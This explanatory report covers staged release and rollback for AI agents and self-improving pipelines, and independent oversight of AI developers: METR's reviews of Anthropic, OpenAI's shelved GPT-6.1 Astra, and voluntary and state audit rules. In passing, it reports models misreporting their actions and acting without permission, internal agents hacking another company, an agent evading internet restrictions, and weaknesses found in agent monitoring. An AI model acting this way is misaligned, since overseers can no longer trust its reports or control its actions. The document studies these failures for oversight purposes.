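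*Traffic teeing* avoids some of these difficulties. The shop would send a copy of each live request to the candidate and let it act in a test copy of the payment system, without showing the customer its answer. Both versions would handle the same requests, so the shop could use a paired comparison. If they disagreed on 8% of requests, as in the earlier example with 12 fixes and 4 regressions, the shop could detect a 2-point rise with about 1,600 copied requests instead of 13,000 live ones. But the candidate would never see a customer's reply to its own message, so the shop could use teeing before a canary, not in place of one.

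### Failures too rare for a canary to measure

Suppose the new version sends one refund in 2,000 to a stranger's card. A canary of 3,500 requests has a 17% chance of containing no such case. If it contains two, they raise the failure rate by less than 0.1 points, too little for any comparison of averages to detect. Even if none appear, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,170. Google's model of the damage a canary can do covers only service availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks.

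The shop therefore needs alarms that respond to a single event. Ordinary code can block a refund to a card the customer didn't use for the order, or a refund that brings the total refunded above the price paid. Either attempt should also stop the canary until a person has investigated. A reply that contains another customer's address should do the same, although code will catch that less reliably.

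The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that put more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update was a configuration file containing no new program code. It told software already on the computers which suspicious behaviour to look for, much as a new line in a prompt directs an existing agent.

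CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 fields. The code that applied these rules supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the two rules added on July 19 required a specific value in that field. The software then tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed Windows.

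A checking program had approved the file because it compared rules with a definitions file that listed 21 fields, but the software did not supply 21 values. The 12 automated test cases did not reveal this mismatch because they had a wildcard in the 21st field. The earlier successful releases did not reveal it either, because none of them had used that field.

CrowdStrike has since added safeguards at several points:

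| Safeguard | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Compare the number of fields with the number of values when building the software | Revealed the mismatch before the February release |
| Test every field with a specific value | Exposed the fault during development |
| Check the length of the list before reading from it | Prevented the crash despite the faulty file |
| Have the checking program compare rules with the values actually supplied | Rejected the file in July |
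| Test every new rule in the software that will apply it | Crashed a test machine instead of customers' computers |
| Release new rules to successively larger groups | Limited the crashes to the first group |

The last two would have worked even if nobody had suspected the 21st field. A rollback alone would have been less useful, because a computer that keeps crashing may not run long enough to receive a corrected file. About 99% of the affected software was back online by July 29, ten days later.

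The refund shop could make the same kind of mistake if its checking program and its gift-card tool read the same table of payment methods. An error in the table would then produce wrong refunds that the checking program marks as correct. The shop should also release changes to prompts and policies in stages, even if they look like mere configuration.

### Approval boards and peer review

The main evidence against requiring more people to approve each change after a serious failure comes from DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of software teams by a Google research programme. Respondents who needed approval for significant changes from an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or from a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. The survey also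 supported a possible explanation, that extra approvals slow down releases, so teams put more changes into each one and the larger releases are riskier.

The survey can't prove that the boards caused the poor performance. Companies with frequent failures may be more likely to create boards, which could also hide a real benefit of having one. But anyone who proposes a board to reduce failures should have some evidence that it will.

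DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to have a colleague review each change during development, while automated tests check for faults. This preserves segregation of duties because the person who wrote the change still can't approve it alone. The colleague also knows the code, whereas members of an outside board may not understand what a change will do. Boards can still coordinate teams and decide business trade-offs, and the guidance recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. In the refund shop, one reviewer and the automatic gate might be enough for a change to the wording of replies, but a change to who can receive money should have a second reviewer.

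AI-written code makes fast checks more important. DORA's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* found that greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable delivery, meaning more failed changes and unplanned repairs. A year earlier, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. DORA also tested the argument that instability matters less when AI lets teams repair faults quickly, and found no support for it. These findings compare survey respondents, 61% of whom never used AI in an autonomous "agent mode", so they provide only indirect evidence about self-improving pipelines.

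InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify adjusted its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity because AI had more than doubled the number of code changes it merges each month. At CloudKitchens, more than 80% of service releases go through a canary. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen credit careful human inspection with keeping code quality steady so far, but expect companies to want lighter safeguards as AI writes more of the code.

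### Agent pipelines with staged release

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies similar rules to agents in its guidance *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*. It advises developers to collect feedback from live use, but not to let an agent change its own behaviour in response while it is running, because the feedback is noisy and a bad automatic update could affect every copy of the agent at once. Developers should test changes offline, then release them gradually. AWS also recommends alarms on the feedback system. Without them, the refund shop might receive no complaints for a week and not realise that its complaints form was broken.

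Salesforce has a weekly loop that improves a generator of *skills*, which are folders of instructions for AI agents. Sechdeva, in *Closing the Loop*, explains how it turns repeated comments from human reviewers into changes to the generator:

1. It starts only if people have merged at least 15 new skills and no earlier improvement is still awaiting review. This keeps one reviewer's tastes from having too much influence.
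2. A model groups similar comments and ranks them by frequency and severity.
3. An editing agent makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines.
4. The evaluator checks whether a generated skill activates on the right requests, follows 21 formatting rules and satisfies a model judge. Any regression stops the cycle.
5. A person reviews the proposed change.

A strict rule against regressions will sometimes reject a good edit by chance, but here that usually means a week's delay. The loop made changes in only two of the first six cycles. Sechdeva interprets this as the system running out of things to fix. However, three cycles stopped because they had too little new material, which could also happen if people submitted fewer skills. More convincingly, when Salesforce's conventions changed before the seventh cycle, reviewers flagged the outdated guidance in five proposals and the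 loop corrected it.

Salesforce plans to make human review optional once its automated reviewer is reliable enough. But the automated reviewer improves by learning which of its comments people accept or dispute, and which problems people catch that it missed. If people stopped reviewing, the company would lose that evidence, so it should still have people review at least a random sample.

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. The pipeline collects conversations that went badly, has a coding agent write a repair, and reruns the failed tasks in isolated copies of the new version. If the repair works, the user receives a message and decides whether to install it. A separate program on the host computer then replaces the agent and checks its health every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks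 in a row succeed, the update is complete. Otherwise, the program restores the last version known to work. Because it runs outside the agent, it can do this even if the new version fails to start.

MOSS doesn't use a canary release, in which a new version handles a small share of traffic first, because each agent is a single copy tied to one user's conversations, memory and passwords. Splitting the traffic would mean moving or duplicating all of this data. A developer with many users could still offer an update to a few of them first, but a repair based on one user's failures may never go to anyone else.

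The health checks also test only whether the agent is running, so a refund agent that sent money to the wrong card would pass all of them. In the case study, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61, but the same tasks had guided the repair. The installation was approved automatically, so the experiment didn't test whether a user can judge a change to the agent's code, which here added 177 lines. In their later theory of reliable self-evolution, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with these safeguards may still get worse at tasks it used to do well.

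### Where agents differ from ordinary software

The refund agent already fails 20% of its requests, so a team can't halt its canary release at the first failure, as it often can when ordinary software crashes. The automatic halt needs a statistical rule, which should allow for repeated checks, as PACE does. If the team ran an ordinary 5% significance test every day for 13 days, it would have about a one-in-five chance of finding a difference between two identical versions at least once.

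Shared memory can also distort the comparison between versions. Suppose the canary wrongly notes that a customer accepts store credit, and the old version reads this note when the customer writes again. Both groups get worse, so the difference between them understates the harm. The shop should give each version its own memory and keep each customer with one version throughout the canary. It should also monitor the absolute failure rate, as Google advises when a canary can affect its control.

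A rollback doesn't automatically undo what the new version has learned. MOSS is designed to preserve memory when it replaces an agent, and its rollback restores the old program but apparently not the old memory. Deleting everything the new version wrote to memory would also lose useful facts, such as a customer's change of address. If each note is labeled with the version that wrote it, the shop can set aside the withdrawn version's notes and check them before the old version uses them.

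A rollback also cannot recover money that the agent has already paid out. The shop could hold the canary's refunds for a day, which would give it time to cancel them but make customers wait. It could also cap the canary's total refunds at $2,000 a day. Staff can use a log of each version's actions to find and compensate customers it wrongly refused, and add the confirmed failures to the historical test set. A person should approve each permanent action whose harm neither a delay nor a cap would limit, such as erasing a customer's only copy of a document.

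## Validation by people outside the development team

The refund shop can give its author, evaluator and release authority separate permissions, but all three still work for the same owner. If the owner wants the new version live before Christmas, all three know it. The evaluator may then decide that a borderline failure was a fault in the test, and nobody in the shop has much reason to object.

A company that develops AI models has the same problem on a larger scale. It earns money by releasing a model, and it chooses the safety tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. If its models help build their successors, the company gains from a new model even before releasing it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made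 them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but staff who believe that estimate will be reluctant to wait for test results.

A company that uses its models to help build their successors makes two promotion decisions about each model, whether to release it to customers and whether to let its own researchers use it to build the next one. A check before the public release may come too late for the second decision.

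### Who can check a company's model

| Checker | Paid by | Can usually see | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The company | Unreleased models, internal data and the staff who built them | Only if the company's leaders let it |
| Contracted or invited tester | The company, or donors | Whatever the company agrees to show, often for a few weeks | No, but it may be free to publish |
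| Auditor | Usually the company | The records needed to check the company against a standard | Only if a law or contract makes release depend on the audit |
| Regulator | The government | Whatever the law or a voluntary agreement allows | Only if the law says so |

The people who can see the most of a pipeline are usually the least independent of its developers. Engineers of critical software distinguish several kinds of independence, and an internal team can have technical independence but rarely has financial independence.

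A government body without legal powers is in much the same position as an invited tester. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluate models before their public release. In June 2026 the president ordered a wider system of government testing, but that is voluntary too, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

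### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said on September 28 that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which assess whether a model does what people intend.

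According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. OpenAI scrapped the release despite the gains, and the refund shop should likewise not let gains elsewhere excuse regressions on its protected tasks.

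An internal team can therefore stop a release, even one day before a developer conference where a new model would have been good publicity. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure. That summer, hundreds of its internal agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's chief executive had just endorsed a call for slower development. Outsiders also can't tell how often the company has released a model after similar results, because it decides which results to disclose.

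The decision also covered only the public release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Yet many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release. The company did pause training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions, so internal checks can stop training as well as a release, but OpenAI again decided when to apply them.

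### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

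METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because better evidence had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. The review shows what an outsider can add, since people who already believe a conclusion can easily miss weaknesses in their argument for it, even if the conclusion is right.

The next, more serious disagreement was over a threshold Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's August report placed its models below this threshold. From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. On November 5 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and a separate review of the August report.

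Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's assessment at length. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence is an index of benchmark scores that includes unreleased models. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI.

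METR separately reviewed public and private versions of the August report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The review matters because an estimate for October can't by itself show that Anthropic was wrong in August. METR also warned that it might be overestimating the speed-up, because progress on messier tasks may be slower or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

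Readers can't check much of this validation. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and about 15 staff interviews, but kept the right to redact anything. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and before publication Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's only recourse was to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and which findings depended on the redacted material.

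Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

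That reason is plausible, but it also suits the company. Redactions don't always matter this much. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the report disclosed any redactions important to its conclusions. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models.

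### Voluntary, binding and proposed rules

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary, one-page document that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. It describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that reads reports from both the team and the auditor.

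At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They seem to have no legal force, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the new federal task force a role in enforcing them. According to the accord, though, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

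Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, and is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A company can't legally skip the audit when the results are likely to be embarrassing. But an annual audit will often come after a release. Two of the internal models that METR examined finished training within about two months of each other, so a developer could train several models between audits.

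The most demanding plan is only a proposal. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving them access similar to an employee's. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would include such evaluators, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is the only one of the three measures aimed directly at the second promotion decision, which is whether to let a model help build its successor.

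### Objections and replies

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids part of this problem because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. But it accepts free access to their models and needs an invitation to do a study like the one at Anthropic, so a company could punish a harsh report by not inviting METR back. METR has still criticized Anthropic's evidence twice this year, so depending on access doesn't always make an evaluator lenient.

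It would be safer if someone other than the company's managers chose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this, as it can already request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

Few people have the expertise for this work, and many of them work for the companies. Six companies now need auditors by the same date. METR believes that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely know more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI accelerates research. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more details.

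However, some useful checks need only a few people. METR's *Updates* describes how one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety research group, did the same at OpenAI in October. Some checks, such as noticing a miscounted survey answer, also don't require expertise in training models.

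Companies worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. METR, an outside evaluator, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working inside the company, because the data then stays on the company's computers. The public would still see only a redacted report, but a regulator or a second reviewer could read the full one and confirm that the redactions don't change its meaning.

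Waiting for outside approval can also slow a company without making it safer. DORA's survey, described earlier, offers some evidence of this for ordinary software. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, long enough for a fast-moving company to finish another model. Reviewers who follow a model throughout its development would have less to do at the end. An 11-week study would fit within Amodei's proposed waiting period if that period were close to 90 days.

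David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until earlier in the year, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge reflects a worry that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. This worry has some basis, since an audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories are unhappy that the government hasn't published its voluntary testing rules.

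Publishing the rules and applying them only to the largest developers, as Illinois does with its audits, would answer much of this complaint. Amodei's plan would also let the government block training at Anthropic. Letting companies police themselves gives them even more control over the standards. Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, doubts that it is wise to trust self-policing so much.

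### Does outside review change release decisions?

There is little public evidence that outside review changes what developers release. OpenAI's own staff stopped Astra. After reviewing the February report, METR expected changes to the text, but customers already had Opus 4.6 by then. METR also reviewed the risk experiments for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly available models, and recommended changes, which OpenAI followed up on. That review concerned how OpenAI tested the models. Better tests could lead to better decisions, but the review doesn't show that OpenAI would otherwise have released something different.

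The most suggestive case of outside influence is Anthropic's statement, in an amended securities filing on November 10, that it had met its threshold. The filing came five days after METR published its findings. Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had the same data and had already promised to say where it stood. Meeting the threshold commits the company to stronger security and monitoring but doesn't require it to hold back a model.

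Outside review may have effects that nobody can observe, such as a company testing more carefully because it knows METR will read the results. To measure the visible effects, a company could write down each decision it intends to make, and the evidence for it, before the reviewers report. Anyone comparing those records with the final decisions could then see how often the review changed them.
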